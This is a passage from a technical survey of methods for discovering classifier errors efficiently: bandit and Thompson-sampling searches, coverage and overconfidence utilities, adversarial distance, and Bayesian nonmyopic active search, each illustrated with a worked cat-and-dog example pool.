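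The method then draws a plausible failure rate at random for each scenario, with a wider spread for scenarios that have had fewer trials, and multiplies it by the harm a failure would do. It runs the scenario with the highest result. This is called Thompson sampling. With 50 trials, using the features raised the share of achievable weighted failures found by about four percentage points. By 300 trials, the version without features did just as well, because it had enough data on each scenario. In the example pool, with a similar model, an error in one small group of pale animals could be a reason to check the other groups of pale animals.

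### Combining human search with algorithms

In several later methods, people do more than supply labels. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) first finds simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a text containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A bandit algorithm picks a rule, and a worker sees a review that meets the rule's condition. If the review is negative, the worker has confirmed an error. If not, the worker tries to edit it into a negative review that still meets the condition, such as "The best way to waste an evening."

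This approach achieved 32–69% more utility than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues on three text datasets. But picking the rules at random worked about as well, so the gain isn't evidence that learning where errors cluster was useful. The comparison was also uneven, because workers could invent reviews that the classifier got wrong, whereas the older bandit could only find errors already in the pool. Invented reviews are of little use to someone who needs to correct an existing set of predictions.

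Other methods ask people to describe errors so that an algorithm can look for more. In a design by Liu and colleagues (2020), summarised by Han and colleagues, people describe patterns in the classifier's mistakes, and a second classifier learns from those patterns to find further examples.

*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to photographs of rooms and other scenes. The system divides the images into groups and picks a representative image from each. Workers list the objects that ought to identify the scene, then name the objects in the areas that most influenced the classifier. In one example, the classifier mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it relied on the chair and ceiling rather than the oven and sink. The system then marks other images in the same group as likely errors if the classifier labelled them with high confidence.

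Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report 31% better detection than earlier methods, with two to three errors detected per annotated image. But each annotation takes far more work than a label, because workers have to draw boxes, name objects and rate their relevance. A fair comparison would count hours of work as well as images. The method also depends heavily on the groups, because one misleading representative could cause a whole group of correct predictions to be flagged as likely errors.

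Han and colleagues use human descriptions in another way. For each image, they find the most similar images twice, first by the classifier's features and then by captions that people have written. When the two sets differ widely, they treat the classifier's prediction as suspect. They then add the suspect images to the training data with their true labels, retrain the classifier and repeat. Cost is again a problem, because the method needs captions for every image in the test set, and a caption that mentions an aeroplane already gives the label. The method may improve a classifier when captions already exist, but it would save little if someone had to pay for them.

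Dong, Zhang and Demartini, in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2020), go back to asking people only for labels. They use a second network, trained separately from the classifier, to sort the images into clusters. People first check the images whose cluster disagrees with the classifier's label. The researchers then train the second network on the answers, leaving the classifier unchanged. The second network makes new predictions for the remaining images, and people check the new disagreements next.

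If the second network grouped white dogs with other dogs, this method could pick out group C before anyone had checked any images. This would avoid having to check images from every group first, but it relies on the second network already recognising what the classifier missed.

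## Rewarding errors that cover more ground or contradict high confidence

Many of the searches described so far count errors, so the eighth white dog labelled "cat" adds as much to the total as the first. That suits someone who plans to correct the labels one by one, but someone who wants to know where the classifier goes wrong learns little from the eighth dog. Researchers have also proposed valuing each error found by how much of the pool it represents, or by how unlikely it was, given the classifier's confidence.

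### Three objections to counting errors

In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) object that the error count Lakkaraju and colleagues used gives full value to near-duplicates. After five errors in one part of the pool, a sixth from the same part counts as much as the first error from a new part.

Five nearly identical misclassified images also add as much to the count as five varied ones from the same weak spot, but the varied ones show more about how far the weakness extends. Finally, an error on a very unusual input counts as much as an error on a common type of input, although the common type will occur far more often.

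Searches that use earlier results to choose what to check next are especially prone to finding similar errors, because they return to places where they have already found some. In Bansal and Weld's test on cat and dog photographs, most of the first five errors that the best bandit policy found were photographs of striped tabby cats near a cage.

### Coverage utility

Bansal and Weld's alternative treats each found error as an example of how the classifier behaves on similar inputs. The utility of a set of checks is

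U = sum over every input x in the pool of c(x) × (similarity of x to the nearest found error)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and shrinks with distance. The experiments used e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how far one error's coverage extends. The factor c(x) gives more weight to covering confident predictions. The utility is zero if the searcher has found no errors.

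Suppose images in the example pool have a similarity of 1 to images in their own group and 0 to all others. An error in group A then covers 40 images with confidence 0.70, so it is worth 40 × 0.70 = 28. An error in B is worth 47.5 and an error in C is worth 9.5. Further errors in the same group add nothing. One error from each group therefore gives the maximum total of 85, while all eight errors in C together give 9.5. Counting errors would instead rank the eight errors in C above the three from different groups.

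Returns diminish because the coverage of x depends only on the most similar error found. A new error improves that coverage only if it is more similar to x than every earlier error, and the gain is the difference between its similarity and the previous best. If the new error has a similarity of 0.8 and the previous best is 0.3, the gain is 0.5. If the previous best is 0.6, the gain is only 0.2. Finding other errors first never lowers the previous best, so it never increases the gain from the new error. A utility with this property is submodular.

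The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which gives credit for the neighbours an error covers whether or not the classifier got them wrong too. An error in B gets the largest reward, although the classifier is right about 48 of the 50 images there. Bansal and Weld acknowledge a related gap, which is that a correct prediction gets no reward even though it can help to show where a weak spot ends.

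### Choosing checks by expected coverage

Bansal and Weld's method picks the input with the highest value of p(x) multiplied by the utility that x would add if it were an error. It starts from the classifier's confidence, with p(x) = 1 − c(x), and then updates the estimate by group:

p(x) = (λ × starting estimate + errors found in the group) ÷ (λ + checks made in the group)

Here λ is the number of imaginary checks that the starting estimate counts for. For an image in group C, p(x) starts at 0.05. If λ is 2, one error in the group raises p(x) to (0.1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.37, and a second raises it to 0.53. If the first check finds a correct prediction instead, p(x) falls to 0.03.

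A single error can therefore change the estimate a lot, which helps when the budget is small but can also mislead. If the first check in group B found an error, p(x) would rise to 0.37 there too, even though only one of the remaining 49 predictions is wrong.

In the example pool, this search would begin in A, where the expected gain is 0.30 × 28 = 8.4, compared with 2.4 in B and 0.5 in C. After finding an error in A, it would have nothing more to gain there, so it would move to B. The expected gain in B would fall to the level of C only after eight correct predictions in a row. With ten checks, the search would rarely reach the white dogs.

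This happens mainly because the confidence is misleading. Someone who knew the true error rates would start in C, where the expected gain is 0.80 × 9.5 = 7.6, compared with 7.0 in A. Even then, the margin would be small because C has only ten images to cover.

### When the greedy guarantee applies

Bansal and Weld's search is greedy, meaning it always takes the check with the largest expected gain and doesn't plan further ahead. For submodular utilities like this one, a theorem guarantees that greedy choices achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible utility for the same number of choices. Bansal and Weld stress that the guarantee applies only to a searcher who already knows where all the errors are. Their real search has no guarantee, because any check may turn up a correct prediction and add nothing. They used the searcher who knows all the errors as a benchmark, and the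 real search achieved about 61% of that benchmark's utility on average.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends the 63% guarantee to some searchers who learn the outcomes as they go. For example, when someone is placing sensors that may fail, greedy placement achieves at least 63% of the expected utility of the best adaptive policy, provided the sensors fail independently.

The argument fails when one success makes another more likely. In a counterexample from the same paper, the items are either all successes or all failures, with equal probability, and the utility is the number of successes found. The first check has an expected gain of 1/2. If it finds a success, the next check has a gain of 1, so returns increase.

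Errors in group C behave in much the same way. Finding one white dog makes its neighbours more likely to be errors but reduces the coverage they would add. The theorem for independent outcomes doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### Diminishing returns for each kind of error

Coverage depends on a measure of distance. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, instead sort the targets into kinds and make each further find of the same kind worth less. Their targets include drug compounds, but the method would also apply to errors. Their main utility is

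U = sum over kinds k of ln(1 + number found of kind k)

Suppose a searcher has found five dogs labelled "cat" and no foxes labelled "cat". A sixth dog would add ln 7 − ln 6, or 0.15, to the reward, while a first fox would add ln 2, or 0.69. A check with a 20% chance of finding a fox is therefore worth about as much as one with a 90% chance of finding another dog.

The choice of utility can greatly change what a search finds. Nguyen and Garnett searched for nine kinds of active drug compound with a budget of 500 tests. A policy that counted all compounds equally found 415 on average. One that maximised the sum of the square roots of the nine counts found only 304, but these were spread more evenly across the nine kinds and scored 38.9 on the square-root measure, compared with 32.1 for the larger set. Policies built for the square root and for the logarithm each did well on the other's measure,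 so rewarding variety mattered more than the exact formula.

Nguyen and Garnett also prove that no policy with a practical (polynomial) running time can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's utility in every case. Their proof constructs a pool with a large group of targets whose location is revealed only by a small set of inputs that a search would almost never find. This worst-case result doesn't mean that ordinary pools are as difficult.

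A more practical limitation is that the method assumes the searcher knows how many kinds of error there are. The searcher could divide errors by true label, such as dog or fox, but white dogs and blurry dogs would then both count as dogs labelled "cat", even if the classifier had a separate problem with each.

The utility in *ProbeLLM* rewards finding both many distinct patterns of failure in a language model and enough cases to support each pattern. One misclassified photograph of a white dog isn't enough to tell whether pale fur, snow in the background or something unique to that photograph misled the classifier. A second and third white dog can help distinguish these explanations, although coverage utility may give them almost no value.

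In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) reward unfamiliar tests instead of varied errors when searching for failures of robots and self-driving systems. They argue that testing only where failure looks likely may turn up duplicates, while testing only where little is known may turn up harmless cases. Their method clusters the scenarios tested so far and shortlists new ones that lie far from every cluster or between clusters. It then keeps those where failure looks likely, based on past tests and easy-to-run simulations, and tests a varied selection of them. The method credits a scenario for being unfamiliar before the outcome is known, whereas Bansal and Weld credit coverage only after a check has found an error.

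### Errors that the confidence already implies

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette argue that errors found at the rate a classifier's confidence implies only confirm that the confidence is right. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes with 0.65 confidence, the usual threshold for high confidence, so a search can collect many high-confidence errors without finding a fault in the classifier.

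Maurer and Bennette want to find overconfidence, where the classifier is wrong more often than its confidence implies. They reason that people can prepare for the errors they expect, for example by having someone review doubtful predictions. People take fewer precautions with confident predictions, so unexpected errors in them can do more damage.

Their utility borrows from the problem of where to build facilities such as warehouses. A company wants profitable sites, but it also wants every customer to be near one. Here a found error plays the part of a warehouse, and the inputs in the pool are the customers:

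W = sum over found errors of ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) − average distance from each input in the pool to the nearest found error

The reward for an error is 1.2 at confidence 0.70, 3.0 at 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99. If the confidence is accurate, finding an error at confidence c takes 1 ÷ (1 − c) checks on average, or 20 checks at 0.95. Maurer and Bennette use the logarithm of this number as the reward so that the search won't spend a limited budget looking for extremely rare errors.

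The second part of the formula rewards coverage, but its influence depends on the units used to measure distance. Suppose images in different groups of the example pool are 1 unit apart, images in the same group are 0 units apart, and the searcher has already found an error in A. An error in B would then add 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5, and an error in C would add 3.0 + 0.1 = 3.1. If the units were a tenth of the size, the second part would be ten times larger, so B would add 3.0 + 5.0 = 8.0 and C would add 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0. Maurer and Bennette suggest that users could rescale the two parts to suit their priorities.

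### What the logarithm rewards

For a calibrated classifier, and leaving out the distance term, the expected reward of a check at confidence c is

(1 − c) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − c))

If e is the error probability 1 − c, this becomes −e ln e, which has slope −ln e − 1. The slope is zero when ln e = −1, so the expected reward peaks at an error probability of 0.37, or a confidence of 0.63. Above that confidence, the expected reward falls, from 0.36 at 0.70 to 0.15 at 0.95 and 0.05 at 0.99. For a calibrated classifier and a threshold of 0.65, the reward therefore favours checking labels in the same order as uncertainty ranking.

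The order changes only when the searcher has reason to think p(x) is above 1 − c(x). At the true error rates in the example pool, the expected reward is 0.30 in A, 0.12 in B and 2.40 in C, so a searcher who knew those rates would check C first.

But the reward does not always favour the most overconfident predictions. A prediction with confidence 0.95 and a true error probability of 0.10 is twice as likely to be wrong as its confidence implies, and its expected reward is 0.30. A calibrated prediction with confidence 0.70 has an expected reward of 0.36, so the search would check the calibrated prediction first. Without the logarithm, every calibrated prediction would have an expected reward of exactly 1, and the overconfident one would have 2. The logarithm steers the search away from very rare errors, but it also makes the reward a less precise measure of overconfidence.

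### Estimating overconfidence with a surrogate model

Bansal and Weld update p(x) one group at a time, while Maurer and Bennette fit a surrogate model to all the answers so far. They use logistic regression, which gives a weight to the confidence and to each feature of the input, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability:

p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = β₀ × c(x) + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + …

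After every check, the searcher refits the weights β. If several pale animals turn out to be misclassified, the weight on pale fur may rise, increasing p(x) for every pale animal in the pool, not just those in one group.

The method uses 1 − c(x) until the searcher has found at least one error and one correct prediction, because the model can't be fitted without both. In the example pool, that would send the first checks to group A. The search would move to C once the model's estimated error rate there rose just above 10%, far below the true rate of 80%, because the reward for an error in C is 2.5 times that for one in A. But answers from A alone may not raise the model's estimate for pale dogs. Maurer and Bennette acknowledge that the method learns slowly when the budget is low, and suggest looking for better ways to choose the first checks.

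### The standardised discovery ratio

Maurer and Bennette also needed a way to compare searches that had been designed for different utilities. They adapted a measure from medical statistics, which divides the number of deaths in a group of patients by the number expected from their initial risks. The standardised discovery ratio is

errors found ÷ sum of (1 − c) over the checked inputs

A ratio of 1 means the checks found as many errors as the confidence implied. In the example pool, uncertainty ranking finds 2.5 errors on average where the confidence implies 3, a ratio of 0.83. Checking all of group C finds 8 errors where the confidence implies 0.5, a ratio of 16.

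The ratio is unreliable when the expected number of errors is small. Based on the classifier's confidence, ten checks in group B should find 0.5 errors, and on average they find 0.4. But about 36% of random sets of ten images from B contain at least one error, which makes the ratio 2 or more even though the classifier isn't overconfident there.

A high ratio also needs careful interpretation when the searcher chose the inputs. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) proves that if a random sample has an expected ratio above 1, the classifier must be overconfident at some level of confidence, but notes that the proof doesn't cover samples chosen by a search.

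Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.80 and gets 20 wrong, so it is calibrated at that confidence. If exactly 20 of the images are blurry and those are the ones it gets wrong, a searcher who checks only the blurry images finds 20 errors where 4 were expected, a ratio of 5. The searcher has found a real weakness, but not evidence that 0.80 is too high on average.

### Adversarial distance

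The same researchers looked for signs of overconfidence that would show up before anyone checked a label. They measured how much an image has to change before the classifier gives it a different label, and compared that with the change needed for other images at the same confidence. They call the difference adversarial distance, after adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier. The calculation has four steps:

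1. Start with a heavily altered version of the image that already gets a different label. Move it towards the original in small random steps, keeping the different label, to find a small change that is still enough.
2. Measure that change as the average difference per pixel.
3. Repeat for the whole pool and fit a smooth curve that predicts the change from the confidence.
4. Subtract the predicted change from the actual change.

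The searcher checks the images with the lowest adversarial distance first. Suppose that images with confidence 0.95 typically need an average change of 0.020 per pixel, but one image of a white dog needs only 0.008. Its adversarial distance is 0.008 − 0.020 = −0.012, so the searcher checks it early. Like uncertainty ranking, this ranking is fixed in advance and needs no labels.

Bennette and colleagues explain why this might work by distinguishing robust features from fragile ones. A classifier may label a white dog "cat" because of its colour, while the dog's dark nose still counts slightly towards "dog". A small change to the image can then change the predicted label. In one experiment, they removed black cats from the training data, so the classifier learned to associate light colours with cats. The errors the search found were generally dogs with light fur or against a light background.

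This first version worked only for images. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extends it to any classifier with numerical inputs. The extended method generates 50,000 artificial inputs, records the classifier's confidence on each, and trains a neural network to imitate the classifier. The network's gradients show which way to move an input to change its label, and running the original classifier confirms when the label has changed. The remaining steps are the same as for images.

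The extended method needs no extra labels, but it needs a great many predictions from the classifier, which an online service might charge for or limit. Bennette and colleagues also expect the imitation to become less accurate as the number of features grows, and their largest test used only ten.

Independent evidence suggests that errors tend to lie close to the point where the predicted label changes. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) found that, in one image network, the typical change needed to flip a wrong prediction was less than a fifth of that needed to flip a correct one. But wrong predictions also tend to have lower confidence, so this finding alone doesn't show that distance adds any information about errors beyond confidence.

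In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured how much a classifier's raw scores moved under mild changes to an image, such as slight rotation and blur. Among ordinary images with a similar gap between the top two scores, this movement barely distinguished errors from correct predictions. It ranked a random error above a random correct prediction 51.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was more useful when noise had corrupted the images and made the classifier's confidence misleading.

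This result suggests that adversarial distance may help less with ordinary images than it did in the 2020 experiments, which all involved planted faults: biased training data, colour photographs replaced by grey ones at test time, and excessive training. It doesn't refute the method, because mild changes are not the same as the smallest change that flips a label.

In both papers on adversarial distance, the ratio of found to expected errors often fell as the search moved down the ranking. Bennette and colleagues therefore suggest using adversarial distance for the first few checks and then switching to a surrogate model. In the example pool, those first checks could find the errors in group C that the surrogate needs, if the white dogs do flip more easily than the cats in group B.

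### Objections and intended users

Maurer and Bennette object that coverage utility rewards errors near confident predictions, even if the classifier was not confident in the errors themselves. An error at confidence 0.66 earns a high score if it lies among many images with confidence 0.95. A search can therefore score well by finding many unsurprising errors. In their tests, checking the least confident predictions earned more coverage utility than Bansal and Weld's search, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported.

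Bennette and colleagues add that a reward for variety may be unnecessary. They measured how widely five kinds of search, including random choice, spread their checks over the pool, and found little difference. But they measured the spread of all the checked inputs, not just the errors, and a search could check inputs all over the pool and still find errors in only one part of it. Each of their datasets also had one deliberately planted fault, which makes it hard to test whether a search would find several faults.

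One objection to the standardised discovery ratio is that it ignores duplicates. Eight white dogs give a ratio of 16 even if they all reveal the same fault. In the example pool, the verdict depends strongly on the choice of utility. The averages below again assume that one error covers its whole group, and leave out the distance term in Maurer and Bennette's utility.

| Ten checks | Errors found | Coverage utility | Sum of logarithmic rewards | Discovery ratio |
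|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | 2.5 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Random | 2 | 33 | 4.2 | 1.33 |
| All of group C | 8 | 9.5 | 24 | 16 |

Random checks have the highest coverage utility because they can find errors in all three groups. Checking all of C is best on every other measure.

Counting the errors found is the right measure for someone who will correct each one, such as an archivist cleaning up a catalogue. Every correction is useful, even if the error was unsurprising or resembled an earlier one.

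Coverage utility suits someone who has bought a classifier and wants to know its limits before using it on their own data, which is the user Bansal and Weld have in mind. It works best if the pool resembles the inputs the classifier will receive later, because it gives most weight to crowded regions. If the user already has a list of the kinds of error that matter, a utility with diminishing returns for each kind would be simpler and wouldn't need a measure of distance.

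Searching for overconfidence suits someone who already uses a classifier's confidence to decide what to review. Suppose a clinic sends every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor and accepts the rest. The doctor will see everything in group A, so finding errors there in advance has little value. The clinic has also accepted that about one in twenty predictions at confidence 0.95 will be wrong, and group B's error rate is no higher. Only the errors in group C would give the clinic a reason to change its rule.

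## Modelling the probability of error and planning several checks ahead

The searches described so far estimate how likely each input is to be an error, then choose which to check by a fixed formula, such as the highest expected gain or a mean plus a bonus. A fully Bayesian search instead starts from a probability model of where the errors might be, works out what each possible check could reveal, and picks the check that should lead to finding the most errors by the time the budget runs out.

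### A distribution for each group's error rate

The simplest model assumes that all inputs in a group share one unknown error rate and describes that rate with a Beta distribution. Its parameters a and b act like counts of imaginary checks made before the search, with a finding errors and b finding correct predictions. Their sum is the prior weight. After n real checks, r of which found errors, the distribution becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). Its mean, (a + r) ÷ (a + b + n), is the error probability p(x) for every unchecked input in the group. Bansal and Weld's estimate uses the same arithmetic, but a full distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

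Ji and colleagues take the prior mean from the classifier's confidence and give it a weight of 2. At confidence 0.95, the prior is Beta(0.1, 1.9), which has a mean of 0.05 and gives a 5.5% chance that the group's error rate is above 30%. Finding one error then raises p(x) to 0.37. With a prior weight of 20, the mean would be the same, but the chance of an error rate above 30% would be 0.1%, and one error would raise p(x) only to 0.10.

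### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used on the airline-booking agent, can use these distributions directly. It draws an error rate from each and checks a random input from the group with the highest draw. As answers accumulate, the draws settle close to the true rates, and most checks go to the group with the highest error rate. Ji and colleagues found this more reliably efficient than adding a bonus for uncertainty, which is what the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues does.

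In the example pool, with a prior weight of 2, the first check goes to group A about 80% of the time and to B and C about 10% each. Always choosing the group with the highest mean would send all ten checks to A, whatever the checks found, because even nine correct predictions in a row would leave A's mean at 0.6 ÷ 11, or 0.055, which is still above the 0.05 for B and C.

In 2020, Ji and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on image and text classifiers that were standard at the time. They measured what share of the test set they had to label to identify the predicted class with the lowest accuracy.

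| Dataset | Classes | Random checks | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 1,000 | 96.9% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 81.1% | 24.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 20 | 53.9% | 16.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| DBpedia (text) | 14 | 8.0% | 11.6% |

The savings were largest with many classes, because random checks use most of their labels on classes that are clearly not the worst. The savings came from choosing which examples to check, since random checks with the confidence-based prior still needed 94.7% of the labels on ImageNet. For estimating the accuracy of every class, the improvement came from the prior instead. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, the prior cut the typical error from 30.7 to 15.0 percentage points, and Thompson sampling did not reduce it further.

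Ji and colleagues did not report how many errors each method found, so these savings apply only to locating a weak class. They grouped inputs by predicted class or by confidence, and neither grouping would separate group C from group B in the example pool. Their model also treats the groups as independent, so checking a label in one group doesn't change the estimates for the others.

Another weakness of Thompson sampling for error search is that it doesn't account for the remaining budget. It explores as readily on the last check, when no later check can use the information, as it would with a thousand checks left.

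### Calculating the best next check

The active search of Garnett and colleagues does use the budget, because it applies the earlier sum of immediate and later errors at every remaining check. Let V(b, H) be the number of errors that the best possible policy finds on average with b checks left, where H is the history of answers so far. Then V(0, H) = 0, and for larger b:

V(b, H) = the highest value, over all unchecked x, of p(x) + p(x) × V(b − 1, H and "x is an error") + (1 − p(x)) × V(b − 1, H and "x is correct")

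The best next check is the x that gives this highest value. With one check left, the terms containing V(0, …) vanish, so the policy picks the x with the highest p(x). With two left, for each x, the searcher imagines both answers, finds the best final check after each, and averages the results.

Suppose a searcher has two checks and knows that the error rate in group A is 0.30. The error rate in a new group, D, is uncertain, with a prior mean of 0.25 and a prior weight of 1. Using both checks in A finds 0.60 errors on average.

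Starting in D finds 0.25 on the first check, but the answer moves the estimate for D a long way. An error raises it to (0.25 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.625, so the searcher stays in D. A correct prediction lowers it to 0.125, so the searcher goes to A. The total is

0.25 + 0.25 × 0.625 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.63

Starting in D is therefore slightly better, although D looks less likely to contain errors. The advantage depends on how uncertain the searcher is about D. With a prior weight of 2, finding an error there would raise the estimate only to 0.50, and both plans would yield 0.60 errors. With any greater weight, starting in A would be better. A larger budget increases D's advantage. With three checks and the original weight of 1, starting in D yields 1.01 errors, compared with 0.90 for staying in A.

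The calculation quickly becomes too long to carry out, because each further check planned ahead multiplies the work by about twice the number of inputs. For a pool of 100 inputs, planning two checks ahead takes about 40,000 evaluations, and planning all ten takes about 10²³.

### How much short-sighted search can lose

The usual shortcut is to plan only a few checks ahead, as if the budget would run out then. Garnett and colleagues prove that this can do worse than planning further ahead by an arbitrarily large factor. Their proof uses clumps, which are sets of inputs that are either all errors or all correct. A searcher who plans only two checks ahead cannot distinguish a clump of two from a clump of a hundred, because either can yield at most two errors in two checks.

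The simplest method is greedy search, which looks one step ahead. Suppose the budget is 100 checks, and there are 100 single inputs, each with an 11% chance of being an error, and 100 clumps of 100 inputs, each clump with a 10% chance of being all errors. Greedy search picks the input most likely to be an error, so it checks all the single inputs and finds 11 errors on average. Looking two steps ahead is enough to make the clumps the better choice. A two-step search checks one input per clump, finds a bad clump after about ten checks, and uses the rest of the budget inside it, finding about 91 errors. With 1,000 checks, 1,000 single inputs at 1.1% and 1,000 clumps of 1,000 inputs at 1%, greedy search still finds 11 errors on average, while the two-step search finds about 901.

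The gap was much smaller on real data. Garnett and colleagues searched 38,079 computer science papers for those from one conference, which made up about 6% of the total. With 500 checks, looking one step ahead found 167 of these papers, two steps found 180 and three steps found 187. Random checks would have found 29. Most of the gain over random checking therefore came from learning from the answers, and looking three steps ahead instead of one found 12% more papers.

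Looking even three steps ahead was possible only with a pruning method, which calculates the most that checking an input could yield, given its current p(x), and discards the input if this is less than the value of checking the input with the highest p(x). Pruning never discards the best choice, but it requires a model in which finding a correct prediction cannot raise p(x) for any other input. It cut the time for one three-step decision from an estimated 146 days to 15 seconds. A four-step decision still took 12 minutes.

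Jiang and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid such losses in every pool, or even guarantee any fixed fraction of the best policy's expected finds. They leave open which kinds of pool would allow a guarantee. Their proof uses the same kind of hidden cluster as Nguyen and Garnett's later proof for diminishing returns.

### An approximation that uses the whole budget

Jiang and colleagues' own method, efficient nonmyopic search, looks to the end of the budget but simplifies what happens there. It assumes that after the next answer the searcher will choose all the remaining checks at once. The best such choice is easy to find, because it consists of the inputs with the highest error probabilities. With b checks left, each input gets the score

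p(x) + p(x) × S(error) + (1 − p(x)) × S(correct)

where S(error) is the sum of the b − 1 highest error probabilities among the other inputs if x turns out to be an error, and S(correct) is the same sum if it does not. Checking x scores well if x is likely to be an error or if its answer could push up the probabilities of many other inputs.

The score is exact when one or two checks remain, or when the answer to the next check would leave the other inputs independent of one another. Otherwise it undervalues what can be learned from later checks. In the three-check example, the score for starting in D is 1.01, which is correct. The score for starting in A is 0.90, but a searcher who started there could still explore D afterwards and reach 0.93. Starting in D has the higher score, so it is still chosen.

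In tests on 118,678 metal alloys, about 4% of which had a wanted property, the method adapted to its budget. With a budget of 900 checks, it found 89 targets in the first 100 checks, while greedy search found 91, but by the end it had found 815 targets to greedy search's 798. With a budget of only 100 checks, it explored less and found 94.5 targets.

The gains were modest in drug discovery too. Across 120 searches, each with 500 checks among more than 100,000 compounds, planning ahead found an average of 303 active compounds with one chemical description and 276 with another. Greedy search found 289 and 255, so planning found 5% and 8% more.

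Larger gains are possible when the targets lie in several separate places. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, searched 70,000 pictures of clothing for items from three of the ten categories. With 100 checks, greedy search found about 52 targets and efficient nonmyopic search about 88. Nguyen and colleagues note that greedy search tends to get stuck in a small region of targets, which is also a risk when looking for several kinds of error.

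### When the model is wrong

Jiang and colleagues warn that planning ahead depends on having the right model and may do harm if the model is wrong. The example pool shows how. Suppose the searcher has ten checks, takes the error rate in A to be 0.30 as the confidence implies, and gives C a prior mean of 0.05 and a weight of 2. Finding an error in C would raise its estimate to 0.37, which would make the other nine checks worth 3.3 errors there. The score for starting in C is

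0.05 + 0.05 × 3.3 + 0.95 × 2.7 = 2.78

This is lower than the 3.00 for staying in A, so the planner never checks a white dog. It finds 2.5 errors, the same as uncertainty ranking. The arithmetic is correct, but the model's estimate of the chance that the first check in C finds an error is only 5%, when the true chance is 80%.

A different prior could change the decision. If the searcher thought that C's images were either all errors or all correct, finding one error would make the other nine checks worth 9, and the score for C would rise to 3.07. The decision therefore depends on how strongly the model links similar inputs, and the searcher has little evidence about that before the first check. Thompson sampling would have a chance of reaching C because its draws are random.

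### Checking in batches

All these policies need each answer before choosing the next input, but annotators and laboratories often work in batches. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in some pools, the best one-at-a-time policy finds more targets than the best batch policy by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to the batch size.

The loss was smaller in ten drug searches with a budget of 500. The best policy found 295 targets with single checks, 301 with batches of 5, and 264 with batches of 100. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the small batches helped by making the search explore a little more.

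A batch also needs variety, because the inputs that look best are often near-duplicates. One way to get variety is to build the batch one input at a time, assuming that each input already chosen is not a target. This lowers the estimated probability that similar inputs are targets, so the next input chosen is less similar. With batches of 100, this method found 241 targets. Assuming instead that every chosen input was a target yielded only 149, fewer than greedy search found with batches of the same size.

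### The cost of searching a large pool

Efficient nonmyopic search has to calculate how each possible answer for each candidate would change the probabilities of the others. With a general model, the time for one decision grows slightly faster than the square of the pool's size. A nearest-neighbour model is much faster because each answer affects only a few similar inputs. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that one decision in a pool of 6.7 million molecules would take about 10 hours, so 100 checks would take six weeks of computing.

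They trained a small neural network to imitate the method's choices. The network takes four numbers for each candidate: its p(x), the remaining budget, the summed probabilities of its nearest neighbours, and how similar those neighbours are to it. They trained it only on small artificial pools, where the original method needs little computation, and it then worked on real pools without retraining. In the clothing search, it found about 86 targets, nearly as many as the original method. In the pool of 6.7 million, it took 37 minutes per decision and found 39.8 targets on average, compared with 36.9 for greedy search, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

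Another way to save time is to score fewer candidates. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) scores only the nearest neighbours of inputs that already have labels, and adds new neighbours after each check. This reduced the computing needed to choose checks by a factor of up to 1,000 and found nearly as many targets as scoring the whole pool. On 10 billion images, one machine could make several rounds of choices in seconds, while the usual approach needed a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

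The saving depends on where the search begins. Coleman and colleagues started each search with a few known targets, and the candidates spread outwards from them. A search for errors may begin with no known errors, and it could miss a cluster like group C if none of the cluster's images is a near neighbour of any checked image.

This computing time matters only for very large pools. With a few thousand inputs, choosing the next check takes far less time than getting its label.

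### Letting every answer inform every input

Separate Beta distributions share information only within a group, so the result depends on how someone drew the groups. A Gaussian process needs no groups. It gives every input an expected score and a variance, and every pair of inputs a covariance, which says how far their scores tend to rise and fall together. If a failure scores 1 and a success 0, the expected score plays the part of p(x). After a check on input z, the model changes its estimates for every other input x:

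new mean of x = old mean of x + [covariance of x and z ÷ (variance of z + noise)] × (score of z − old mean of z)

new variance of x = old variance of x − (covariance of x and z)² ÷ (variance of z + noise)

The noise term allows for some randomness in the scores. An unexpected failure at z raises the estimates for inputs that have a positive covariance with z and does not change the estimates for unrelated inputs.

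The means and covariances are hard to choose before there are any answers. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project for testing generative AI models, takes them from other models' past results. A question's starting mean is the share of other models that failed it. Two questions have a high covariance if the same models tended to fail both.

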